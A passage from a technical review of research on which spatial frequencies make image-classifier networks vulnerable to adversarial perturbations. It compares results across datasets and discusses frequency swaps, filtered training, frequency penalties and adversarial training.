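| CIFAR-10 | 10 | about 31% | 18.5% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet | 80 | about 22% | 36.5% | 13.9% |

Han and colleagues chose a different cut-off for each dataset, but this probably doesn't explain the contrast. The three cut-offs are close together, between 0.27 and 0.31 cycles per pixel. CIFAR-10 also has the largest share of its waves in the low-frequency part, which should have made that part more harmful there.

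On CIFAR-10, DeepFool put a lot of energy into the very lowest frequencies, but these had almost no effect on the network. This again shows that the frequencies with a lot of energy aren't always the ones that cause errors. For most of the attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed above 99% when only the part of the perturbation within a radius of 3 cycles per image was added to the original images.

Splitting the Carlini-Wagner and boundary perturbations by frequency made both parts almost harmless on every dataset. Han and colleagues suggest that these attacks don't exploit the frequency information the network has learned. A simpler explanation is that both attacks search for perturbations only just large enough to change the network's prediction, so removing either part takes the image back across the decision boundary. This test therefore can't show which frequencies matter for such attacks.

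The difference in harm between low and high frequencies also depends on the perturbation budget. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of FGSM, BIM and PGD perturbations could each lower accuracy by more than 50 points. The high-frequency part did more harm, but a defence that removed it would still have left the network very vulnerable to the low-frequency part.

Huang and colleagues (2023) also filtered finished perturbations. They found that the high-frequency part did more harm on CIFAR-10, while the low-frequency part did more harm on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Image size alone can't explain the difference, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are both 32×32 pixels.

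Chen and colleagues, however, saw the same trend on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet when they passed natural and attacked images through low-pass filters. This contradicts Huang and colleagues less than it seems to. A low-pass filter that lets more of the image through also lets more of the perturbation through, so the attack usually gets stronger whichever frequencies matter most. Comparing the low- and high-frequency parts of the same perturbation is a better test.

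### Image size and frequency units

A given frequency in cycles per pixel corresponds to very different detail in a small image than in a large one. The frequencies that Maiya and colleagues number from 0 to 63 each have a fixed scale in pixels.

| Wave in an 8×8 block | Cycles per pixel | Cycles across 32 pixels | Cycles across 64 pixels | Cycles across 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest non-constant wave | 0.0625 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
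| Fastest wave along one axis in the lowest band (0–15) | 0.3125 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Fastest wave along one axis | 0.4375 | 14 | 28 | 98 |

Suppose networks for both datasets relied mainly on detail at 4 to 14 cycles per image, which might show an animal's outline and main parts. In a 32-pixel image, this band is 0.125 to 0.44 cycles per pixel, in the middle and upper part of the range. In a 224-pixel image, it is about 0.02 to 0.06 cycles per pixel, near the bottom. CIFAR-10 perturbations would then look high-frequency and ImageNet perturbations low-frequency, although both changed the same kind of detail.

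Maiya and colleagues tested the effect of image size by shrinking TinyImageNet and ImageNet images and training new networks on them. They report similar behaviour across sizes and conclude that the dataset, not the size, is responsible. If the networks' sensitivity depended only on cycles per image, shrinking the images should have moved it towards higher frequencies in cycles per pixel. However, they compare the maps by eye. They also don't state in the text how far they shrank the images, which matters because halving them would be a much weaker test than reducing them to 32×32.

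The results on CIFAR-100 and MNIST are stronger evidence that image size alone does not explain the contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 and MNIST images are about as small as CIFAR-10 images, yet the low-frequency part of the perturbation did more harm. Size could still contribute to the contrast.

Differences in units and numbering also make papers harder to compare. Guo and colleagues' successful low-frequency attack on ImageNet used waves of up to 13.5 cycles per image along each axis. These are slower than the lowest non-constant wave of an 8×8 block on a 224-pixel image, so nearly all of that attack would fall into the first few of the block's 64 frequencies. Those frequencies are numbered in a zigzag from one corner of the block to the other, so a wave that is constant along one axis and nearly as fast as possible along the other can be number 28. Maiya and colleagues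 therefore count that wave as low-frequency, although it reverses direction at almost every pixel.

A similar difference may explain an apparent conflict over ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues found ImageNet networks most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, but *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* found that perturbation power rose towards the highest frequencies. If the second paper summed the power in each ring of frequencies, as its main text describes, the two results are compatible, because the outer rings contain many more waves and can have more total power even when each wave has less.

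If that measurement instead averaged over each ring, the two results conflict. The number of classes might explain the conflict, since that network was trained on only 50 ImageNet classes rather than the usual 1,000.

### Classes, objects and budgets

The number of classes could explain most of the results. High frequencies did more harm on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, while low frequencies did more harm on the other three datasets of photographs, which have 100, 200 and 1,000. MNIST is an exception, because it also has ten classes but low frequencies did more harm. Its images are white strokes on a plain background, with almost no texture. Having few classes might make a network more sensitive to high frequencies only when the images contain texture to learn from.

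CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also differ in training images per class. Both have 50,000 in total, so CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class and CIFAR-100 has only 500. Even this unusually close comparison therefore changes both the number of classes and the number of examples of each.

Han and colleagues offer another explanation, which is how much of the image the object fills. They argue that attacks make rapidly varying changes on an object, which has outlines and texture, and smooth changes on a plain background. Objects fill most of a CIFAR-10 image. An MNIST digit fills less than a quarter of its image, and most of the ImageNet images that Han and colleagues successfully attacked contain more background than object.

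Han and colleagues illustrate this explanation with one image from each dataset, which is very little evidence. The results on CIFAR-100 also count against it, since objects there fill the frame much as they do in CIFAR-10, yet the low-frequency part still did more harm. A better test would use the same network to compare ImageNet photographs in which the object fills the frame with others in which it is small.

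The perturbation budget is a less likely explanation. Maiya and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 attacker twice the L∞ budget of the ImageNet attacker, but they saw the same behaviour when they repeated the perturbation-gradient measurement with an L2 budget of 1 for every dataset. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this L2 budget allows a typical change per pixel value of 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10, 2.3/255 on TinyImageNet and 0.66/255 on ImageNet at 224×224. The pattern therefore stayed the same even when the CIFAR-10 attacker could make changes seven times as large as the ImageNet attacker could, instead of twice as large.

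Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation tend to change each pixel less in larger images. In *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (2021), perturbations were smaller on 299×299 ImageNet images than on 32×32 CIFAR-10 images for every attack tested. Using the same perturbation budget on both datasets therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. It would be better to compare attacks that succeed equally often on both.

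Han and colleagues tested several perturbation budgets and found that they affect the spectrum. On CIFAR-10, larger budgets made BIM and PGD perturbations more low-frequency, which is evidence against the idea that high frequencies dominated there only because the attacker had a larger budget.

On ImageNet, larger budgets made PGD perturbations more high-frequency, but BIM perturbations stayed low-frequency. Han and colleagues still saw this difference when both attacks ran for the same number of steps, so they attribute it to PGD's random start. Random noise has a flat spectrum, and some of it can remain in the finished perturbation, so part of the high-frequency content here seems to have come from the attack's starting point rather than from the network or the data.

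### Network design and training

A ResNet-18 built for ImageNet may treat high frequencies differently from one adapted to CIFAR-10. Maiya and colleagues used PyTorch's pre-trained ResNet-18 for ImageNet. Its first layers shrink the image to a quarter of its original width and height, which could make the network less sensitive to fine detail. Developers usually remove most of this early shrinking when they adapt a ResNet-18 to 32×32 images, because it would leave too little of the image.

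This could plausibly explain the contrast, but tests with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, make it less likely. VGG-16's early layers usually stay the same when the image size changes, and Maiya and colleagues found the same trends across datasets with it. Han and colleagues used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, so their main comparison changes both the network and the data. But when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with VGG-16, the perturbations had similar characteristics.

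Maiya and colleagues also trained their standard CIFAR-10 network for longer than their TinyImageNet network, with 350 passes through the data rather than 100. They didn't train the standard ImageNet network themselves. Networks may learn different frequencies at different stages of training, so a fairer comparison would use the same schedule for each dataset or measure the networks at several stages.

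### What five datasets can't establish

Taken together, these experiments cover five datasets. The last column combines the one-frequency attacks with the tests on finished perturbations.

| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Classes | More harmful frequencies with standard training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28 | 10 | Low | Han and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 10 | High | Maiya and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Han and colleagues |
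| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 100 | Low | Huang and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64 | 200 | Low | Maiya and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 224×224 or 299×299 | 1,000 | Low | Maiya and colleagues; Han and colleagues |

CIFAR-10 is the only one of the five datasets on which high frequencies did more harm. Three groups found this independently, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one experiment. But with only one such dataset, anything peculiar to it could be the cause, including a combination of features such as small photographs, few classes and many examples of each. Maiya and colleagues overstate their case when they attribute the pattern to "the dataset alone", since a dataset has many such features and usually comes with its own network and training schedule.

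Five datasets also can't show how common high-frequency vulnerability is, because they are standard benchmarks, not a representative sample of the images people use to train classifiers. Medical scans or satellite pictures might behave like CIFAR-10, like ImageNet or like neither. Training on large photographs doesn't always make a model vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. CLIP learned from captioned photographs but was hard to attack with low frequencies under an L∞ budget.

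Some of the possible causes would be easy to separate. CIFAR-100 also groups its 100 classes into 20 broader categories, so training one network on each set of labels would change the number of classes without changing the images. Researchers could also train on ten ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32×32, with 5,000 or 500 images per class where enough exist. Neither experiment would show whether the frequencies in the images cause the vulnerability. Testing that requires altering those frequencies while keeping the labels, image size and network the same.

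## Experiments that alter the frequencies a network can learn from

Researchers can move or delete frequencies within one dataset while keeping the labels, image size, network design and training schedule the same, which isn't possible when comparing different datasets. Any change in which frequencies fool the network must then come from the change to the images. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) ran experiments of this kind on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. The frequencies that fooled the networks mostly changed with those in the data, so the contrast that Maiya and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet probably reflects the images, though network design also plays a part.

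### Measuring margins from low to high frequencies

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins in one block of DCT waves at a time, using a version of DeepFool that stays within the block:

1. Approximate the network as linear near the current image, and find the shortest step within the block that should change the prediction.
2. Take that step, and repeat from the new image until the prediction does change.
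3. Record the L2 norm of the total change, which is the estimated margin.
4. Move to the next block along the diagonal of the DCT, which runs from waves that are slow in both directions to waves that are fast in both.

PGD doesn't suit this task, because its budget is fixed in advance.

In the linear model used earlier, a block has a smaller margin when it holds more of the gradient's energy, so a small margin means that the network is sensitive to the waves in that block. All blocks for a given dataset contain the same number of waves, so comparing them is a fair test of the efficiency version of the claim. On CIFAR-10, the lowest block reaches 3.5 cycles per image along each axis, and the highest covers 12 to 15.5. On ImageNet, the lowest reaches 7.5 and the highest covers 104 to 111.5.

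LeNet, a small early convolutional network, had small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high ones on MNIST, and so did a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The efficiency version of the claim is therefore false for both networks under an L2 budget. A DenseNet-121 had nearly uniform margins on CIFAR-10. Other networks gave similar curves on the same datasets, as did off-diagonal blocks of the DCT. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the DCT with random directions, every block had about the same margin, so the measuring procedure didn't create the differences.

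The uniform margins on CIFAR-10 may be consistent with the attacks described earlier, even though high frequencies did more harm in those attacks. A margin depends on the square root of the gradient's energy, so a block with 50% more of that energy would have a margin only 18% smaller. Margins could therefore look nearly uniform even if the gradient had modestly more energy at high frequencies. The attacks also used L∞ budgets rather than L2.

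### Swapping low and high frequencies

The main experiment reverses the order of each image's DCT coefficients along both axes:

$$x' = D^{-1}(\mathrm{flip}(D(x))).$$

A row of four equal pixels, (1, 1, 1, 1), has DCT coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0). Reversing their order gives (0, 0, 0, 2), which transforms back to about (0.54, −1.31, 1.31, −0.54). The uniform row now alternates in sign but has the same energy. The reversal loses no information, because repeating it restores the original, and it leaves the L2 distance between any two images unchanged.

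Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained new networks on images whose low and high frequencies had been swapped, then measured their margins on test images swapped the same way. The margins largely followed the swap, so network design alone does not determine them. Networks trained on the original MNIST and ImageNet images had small margins at low frequencies. The ResNet-50 trained on swapped images had them at high frequencies, so smaller perturbations could fool it there than at low frequencies. This network classified 224×224 images into 1,000 classes, so neither large images nor many classes prevent high-frequency vulnerability.

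The swap had a less visible effect on CIFAR-10, since a nearly uniform curve looks much the same in reverse, but adversarial training made the effect clear. On ordinary CIFAR-10, the perturbations that PGD computed during training had most of their energy in low frequencies and hardly any in high ones. On swapped CIFAR-10, the reverse was true throughout training. Both runs used a DenseNet-121, seven PGD steps and an L2 budget of 1.

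Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but those in a swapped image can fall outside that range. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore applied the limits to the unswapped version of each attacked image, which gave the attacker the same choices in both runs. The energy version of the claim was false for one network and true for the other, although the attack and the network design were the same.

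However, the swap moves both the images' energy and the information that distinguishes the classes, so it can't show which of them determines the margins.

### Deleting frequencies from the training images

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the 16×16 lowest-frequency DCT components, a quarter of the total. The DenseNet-121 became insensitive to the missing frequencies. For 95% of test images, changing its prediction needed a perturbation in the highest-frequency block with an L2 norm above about 5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is nearly three times the norm of an attack that changes every value by 8/255.

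The network still classified 89.67% of *ordinary* test images correctly, compared with 93.03% after standard training. Training the standard network a little longer on the filtered images also made it insensitive to high frequencies, and its accuracy was 90.79%.

The standard networks coped much worse with filtered images than the filtered-data networks did with ordinary ones.

| Network | Standard training, ordinary test images | Standard training, low-pass test images | Low-pass training, ordinary test images |
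|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.4% | 85.16% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 85.47% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 89.67% |

This asymmetry makes sense if standard training teaches a network to use high frequencies. Deleting them would then change its decisions, while restoring them would have little effect on a network that never learned to use them. The three standard networks lost very different amounts of accuracy, so they may have relied on high frequencies to different degrees even though they learned from the same images.

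The effect is also reversible. A DenseNet-121 trained on a mixture of low-pass and high-pass CIFAR-10 images correctly classified 57.29% of the high-pass test images. After 30 more passes through the low-pass images alone, its accuracy on high-pass images fell to 10.01%, which is chance level, and its high-frequency margins became large. Another 30 passes through the mixture raised its accuracy on high-pass images to 59.11% and restored most of the earlier pattern of margins.

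Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks create decision boundaries only along directions where they find features that help tell the classes apart. They first tested this on synthetic points with 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the two classes. The median margin was 2.5 in the informative direction and 102 within three random directions that contained only noise.

Networks don't use every feature that would help them. Standard networks on MNIST have large margins at high frequencies, even though those frequencies contain useful information. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest 14×14 of the 28×28 frequency components from every MNIST image, a ResNet-18 still learned to classify the images with 98.71% accuracy. A large margin at a frequency therefore shows that the network ignores it, but the frequency may still be informative.

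Another synthetic experiment helps to separate energy from usefulness. The two classes alternated in wide bands along one direction and differed by a small constant amount along another. When the constant difference was below 2% of the alternating pattern's period, the network made almost no use of it. Above 5%, the network used only the constant difference, although the other direction had far more energy. So the network sometimes used a small, simple feature instead of a large, complicated one. These directions weren't frequencies, so the result only suggests how networks might come to use some image frequencies over others.

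### What the inexact mirroring leaves to network design

The margins on swapped MNIST and ImageNet weren't an exact mirror image of the originals. A network that undid the swap and then applied the network trained on ordinary images would perform equally well and have exactly mirrored margins. Training didn't produce that solution, so the data can't explain the difference, and the network's design and the training algorithm must favour some frequencies over others.

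The accuracies support the same conclusion. Swapping frequencies lowered accuracy by 0.01 points on MNIST and by 1.4 to 2.0 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.15% to 68.12%, but this exaggerates the effect because the network trained on swapped images stopped training early, while the comparison network was a pre-trained model. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under attack was 12.5 to 15.1 points lower with swapped images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for swapped data, which may account for some of the difference.

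Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published a more direct test the same year in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020). They built a series of two-class datasets in which a single Fourier wave separated the classes and noise filled every other direction. The task was equally hard for every wave, and logistic regression solved it. Several convolutional networks learned it at some frequencies but did badly at others. Even DenseNet-121 succeeded on only a few of the waves.

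Pooling layers, which shrink the picture inside the network, caused much of this unevenness. Without them, performance was similar across frequencies. Networks also differed in which frequencies they favoured, and performance didn't always rise or fall steadily with frequency, so network design doesn't simply favour one end of the spectrum.

These preferences also matter for real images. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* ranked directions by how readily each network learns from them, then reversed CIFAR-10 in that order instead of by frequency. Every network still fitted the training images almost perfectly but was much less accurate on test images. The paper also tested the effect of adding an artificial feature that gave away the class of every training image. The network neglected the real content of the images when this feature lay in a direction it learned easily, but learned that content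 almost as usual when the feature lay in a hard direction.

The data can override a network's general preference for low frequencies. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) used four synthetic datasets of 32×32 images, each with class information weighted towards a different frequency band. Networks learned the same class first in all four, which suggests that they can start with either low or high frequencies, depending on which separate the classes better.

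Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that the swap rules out network design and the training algorithm as explanations for the margins, and that the information in the data necessarily causes them. The experiment does show that design and training alone don't determine the margins. But a network with different inductive biases might learn different features from the same images. The unused detail in MNIST shows this is possible.

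### Forcing a network to rely on chosen frequencies

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, changed the training loss instead of rearranging the images. They added a penalty when filtering an image changed the network's class scores:

$$L = L_E + \lambda_1\|f(x)-f(x_{\text{low}})\|^2 + \lambda_2\|f(x)-f(x_{\text{high}})\|^2.$$

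Here L_E is the usual classification loss, f gives the class scores, and x_low and x_high are the low-pass and high-pass versions of the image. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strengths of the two penalties. The first penalty encourages the network to produce the same scores from low frequencies alone, and the second does the same for high frequencies.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, SVHN (32×32-pixel photographs of house numbers) and "Small ImageNet" (224×224-pixel ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes). The attack was PGD with full access to the network and an L∞ budget of 0.03, just under 8/255.

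| Dataset | Network | Best accuracy under attack, low-frequency penalty only | Best accuracy under attack, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Similar to VGG | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet28-8 | 0% | 12% |
| Small ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0% | 36% |

The same low-frequency constraint gave an adversarial accuracy of 0.41 on SVHN and 0 on CIFAR-10. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the difference to where each dataset's useful information lies, which is mostly in low frequencies for SVHN and across the spectrum for CIFAR-10. They suggest that, for the same reason, datasets with a wide spectrum benefit more from the two penalties together.

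This comparison is less well controlled than the frequency swap because each dataset had a different network. The result also depended heavily on the cut-off. The 41% on SVHN came from a filter that kept frequencies up to about 6 cycles per image along each axis. With a cut-off of 10, accuracy under attack was 0% on SVHN as well.

The CIFAR-10 results are strong evidence against the necessity version. A network trained to give the same scores with and without high frequencies gained no robustness. When Bernhard and colleagues combined this training with deleting high frequencies from the images, the best network still classified only 11% of attacked images correctly.

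In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, Bu, Huang and Cui (2023) raise the related objection that low-pass filters on input images permanently remove useful information and work poorly on datasets with different frequency features. They instead adjust the balance of low and high frequencies inside the network.

Combining the penalties with adversarial training changed which ones helped. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency penalty gave no robustness alone, but adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 55% to 60% at one cut-off, without reducing accuracy on unmodified images. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had already pushed the network towards low frequencies, so the effect of a penalty depends on the rest of the training method as well as on the data.

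### Sensitivity to noise and transfer between networks

Bernhard and colleagues tested which frequencies each network was sensitive to by adding one Fourier wave at a time to 1,000 correctly classified test images and counting the errors. The standard CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies. The standard SVHN network was sensitive to low frequencies but not to high ones, which may help explain why the low-frequency penalty worked on SVHN.

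CIFAR-10 networks trained on low-pass filtered images became less sensitive to high frequencies as the filter removed more of them. This supports the low-pass result of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues with a different network and measurement, provided that the network's inputs were not filtered during this test.

A filter did stand there in the transfer tests. In these, Bernhard and colleagues computed perturbations on one network and applied them to another, comparing a standard network with networks trained on filtered images. The results were similar on all three datasets:

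- Between the standard network and low-pass networks, fewer perturbations transferred in either direction as the low-pass filter became stricter.
- Perturbations from the standard network transferred well to high-pass networks, whose accuracy under attack was about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on Small ImageNet.
- Perturbations from high-pass networks transferred less well to the standard network as the filter removed more low frequencies.

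The transfer results don't establish Bernhard and colleagues' conclusion that perturbations confined to high frequencies are inefficient and that effective ones must use a wide part of the spectrum. A perturbation computed on a high-pass network exploits what that network has learned, and the standard network may respond to other patterns in the same band. When Maiya and colleagues aimed single-frequency attacks directly at standard CIFAR-10 networks, the high-frequency attacks did the most damage.

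They also compared the spectra of CIFAR-10 perturbations. The spectrum was nearly uniform for the standard network, as Yin and colleagues had found, but mainly low-frequency for a network with a low-pass filter in front of it. The second result is weak evidence about what the network had learned, because the filter would remove high frequencies from the gradient of any network.

### Changing the network's gradient directly

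Only one group seems to have done the frequency swap so far. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) describes it again with the same results, but Modas is one of the original researchers. Later work has more often left the images unchanged and used the loss to change the network's frequency preferences.

In *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, Chan, Ong and Tan (2022) computed the DFT of the loss gradient during training and rewarded the network for having more low-frequency content in that gradient. The reward depends only on the ratio between low and high frequencies, so shrinking the whole gradient doesn't increase it. Reversing the reward's sign pushes the network towards high frequencies instead.

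The experiments used the same type of ResNet-18 on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Pushing the networks towards low frequencies could improve robustness to adversarial perturbations and high-frequency corruptions, but made them less robust to low-frequency corruptions. Pushing them towards high frequencies had the opposite effect. On CIFAR-10, the push towards low frequencies left accuracy on unmodified images at 93.1% but lowered accuracy on images with altered contrast from 75.1% to 73.5%. Two networks trained on the same images can therefore be equally accurate on unmodified test images but sensitive to different frequencies.

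Chan and colleagues also found that standard SVHN networks had gradients with far more high-frequency content than the images, whereas Bernhard and colleagues found their SVHN network insensitive to high-frequency noise. The conflict could be due to differences between the networks or between the tests, since a gradient describes the response to a tiny change and the noise was a change of fixed size. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) also measured and altered the frequencies in the gradient, and found that a model's sensitivity depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

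## How the training method changes the spectrum

Changing only the training method can change which frequencies fool a network. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 moves perturbations from a nearly flat spectrum towards low frequencies. The shift seems to be smaller on ImageNet, where standard networks are already less sensitive to high frequencies. Attempts to make networks robust by having them rely on low frequencies have gained little, so this reliance may not be what makes a network robust.

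### Testing one wave at a time

Adversarial training and training on noisy images both helped networks recognise noisy and blurred pictures, but made them worse at recognising pictures with fog or altered contrast. Fog and contrast changes have most of their energy in low frequencies, while noise has much more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Yin and colleagues therefore suspected that both training methods make networks more robust to high-frequency changes at the expense of robustness to low-frequency ones.

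They tested this by mapping each network's sensitivity:

1. Take a single Fourier wave U, scaled to an L2 norm of 1.
2. Multiply it by a fixed size v and a random sign r, and add it to each colour channel of a test image x, giving x + rvU.
3. Record how often the network misclassifies the result, over many images.
4. Repeat for every frequency, and plot the error rates as a map.

The map is made without gradients, so it shows how well a network handles waves that were not fitted to the image. The waves were also large. On CIFAR-10, v was 4. If the norm applies to each channel separately, the typical change per pixel value is about 32/255, which is four times the usual L∞ budget.

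With standard training, the CIFAR-10 network, a Wide ResNet, was highly sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency waves. Adversarial training made it much less sensitive to higher-frequency waves but more sensitive to the very lowest. Training with Gaussian noise, which adds a fresh random value to every pixel at each step, had the same two effects. Yin and colleagues also tested the networks with random noise made only of waves with at most one cycle per image along each axis, and the standard network's error rate was less than half that of the other two.

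Accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images mostly fits this pattern.

| Test images | Standard training | Gaussian-noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise (grain like that of a photo taken in poor light) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Altered contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

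Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 9 points. The loss was much larger on fog, at 17 points, but smaller on altered contrast, at 5 points. The evidence for a low-frequency weakness is therefore clearer for noise training than for adversarial training.

Noise training had a similar effect on an ImageNet ResNet-50, but the published map covers only the central 63×63 frequencies. These reach 31 cycles per image along each axis, or 0.14 cycles per pixel, and make up about 8% of the waves in a 224×224 image. The map therefore omits the highest frequencies, and even the "higher" frequencies that noise training protected would count as low under most cut-offs. An appendix maps the full spectrum for two ImageNet models, but the waves had a norm of 40 and raised the error rate to at least 95% over a large area around the centre, so the models are hard to compare. Yin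 and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

Training can make a network more robust to noise without making it less robust at low frequencies. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, gave the ImageNet network the largest region of low error around the centre of the map. On CIFAR-10 it raised average accuracy on damaged images from 77% to 86%, with gains on fog and contrast as well as on most kinds of noise and blur. It made these gains even after Yin and colleagues removed the transformations that alter brightness and contrast.

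### Training against chosen frequencies

Yin and colleagues tested whether training on low-frequency noise protects low frequencies, as training on noise seems to protect high ones. They used "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves but worse at recognising foggy images. In the thickest fog, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% after standard training. The fog corruption has a structure that random noise with the same spectrum lacks, so robustness to a band of frequencies need not carry over to every change within that band.

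Maiya and colleagues cite this experiment as finding that training on low-frequency perturbations doesn't protect against them, and report finding the opposite. The two results are compatible, because the fog-noise network did become more robust to low-frequency waves.

In their own experiment, they adversarially trained networks against attacks limited to chosen frequencies. They first divided the 64 waves of the 8×8 DCT block into four equal bands and trained a network against attacks in each band. They then trained 64 networks per dataset, each against attacks using a single wave, and attacked every network at every wave.

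On CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, networks withstood attacks at the frequencies they had trained against, including low ones. Training against middle or high frequencies also protected against a fairly wide range of other frequencies, while training against low frequencies protected against a narrower range. The wider protection may come partly from the sign step, which spreads some of the perturbation's energy to frequencies outside the chosen wave.

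### Trading accuracy for robustness

Protection against single-frequency attacks doesn't show which frequencies matter most when the attacker can use all of them. To find out, Maiya and colleagues mixed low-frequency and high-frequency steps during training:

$$\delta = \lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\text{low}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\text{high}}).$$

Here ∇ₓL_low is the part of the gradient in waves 0–31, ∇ₓL_high is the part in waves 32–63, and α is the step size. The training attack uses only the high-frequency part when λ = 0 and only the low-frequency part when λ = 1. They trained ten networks with different values of λ, using a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training.

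On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, moving weight to low frequencies made networks more robust but less accurate on unmodified images. At λ = 0.9 on ImageNet, however, robustness fell steeply. Maiya and colleagues explain that ImageNet networks are sensitive to middle as well as low frequencies, and that such a high λ gives almost no weight to waves 32–48. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply as λ increased, which they attribute to the greater role of high frequencies in that dataset.

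A second experiment split the budget unevenly over the four bands, as ε/4, ε/3, ε/2 and ε. Networks whose training favoured low frequencies behaved most like networks with ordinary adversarial training. Those whose training favoured high frequencies were more accurate on unmodified images, except on CIFAR-10. Maiya and colleagues conclude that adversarial training only needs to cover the frequencies that matter most, and that developers can partly control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness by choosing which frequencies to cover.

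That trade-off may simply reflect the strength of the attacks used in training. High-frequency attacks do less damage to standard ImageNet networks, and training against weak attacks resembles standard training, which gives high accuracy on unmodified images and little robustness. Lowering ε in ordinary adversarial training would move a network in the same direction. Attack strength would also explain why CIFAR-10 is the exception, because high-frequency attacks are strong there. Comparing training attacks that fool the network equally often would show whether frequency matters beyond its effect on attack strength.

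The value of λ also affects the size of each step. At λ = 0.5, the two parts cancel wherever their signs differ, so many pixels don't change. But this effect is the same at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 0.9, so it can't explain a steady trend as λ increases.

### A general shift, or one peculiar to CIFAR-10?

Many papers describe adversarial training as shifting a network's reliance from high frequencies to low ones. Maiya and colleagues attribute this claim to *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which they say based it on occlusion scores from CIFAR-10 alone.

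Maiya and colleagues agree about CIFAR-10 but not about the general claim. They compared standard and adversarially trained networks on three measures.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation gradient | Moves from high to lower frequencies | Already in low and middle frequencies, then more concentrated |
| Attacks on one frequency at a time | High-frequency attacks do more damage before adversarial training, low-frequency attacks after it | Same ranking of frequencies before and after, with less damage at all of them |
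| Occlusion score | Higher frequencies matter less after adversarial training, as Wang and colleagues found | Low frequencies already matter most, and the scores change at all frequencies |

The one-frequency attacks are the best evidence because they measure vulnerability directly. On the two larger datasets, adversarial training didn't reverse which frequencies were most vulnerable, so Maiya and colleagues are right that a reversal isn't a general effect of the training.

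A weaker form of the claim still holds. Even in their own maps, adversarial training concentrated the perturbation gradients of ImageNet networks further within the low and middle frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* found something similar in a vision transformer on ImageNet, where perturbations for the standard network had more middle-frequency content than those for the adversarially trained one. For photographs, then, adversarial training seems to shift a network's sensitivity towards lower frequencies, starting from high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and from middle frequencies on ImageNet.

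Even this weaker form depends on the images. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies of CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced mainly high-frequency perturbations. Any built-in bias of the training method toward low frequencies is therefore too weak to outweigh that change. Adversarial training appears to concentrate perturbations at the frequencies where the images have most of their energy or their most reliable information.

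### Low-frequency perturbations without adversarial training

Adversarial training makes networks more robust and their perturbations more low-frequency. One way to test whether the change in frequency causes the robustness is to find networks that have the same kind of spectrum without adversarial training and check whether they are also robust.

A diffusion model generates images by learning to remove noise from them. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models* trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of one such model, without changing the model's parameters. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations for this classifier had weak high frequencies, much like perturbations for an adversarially trained network.

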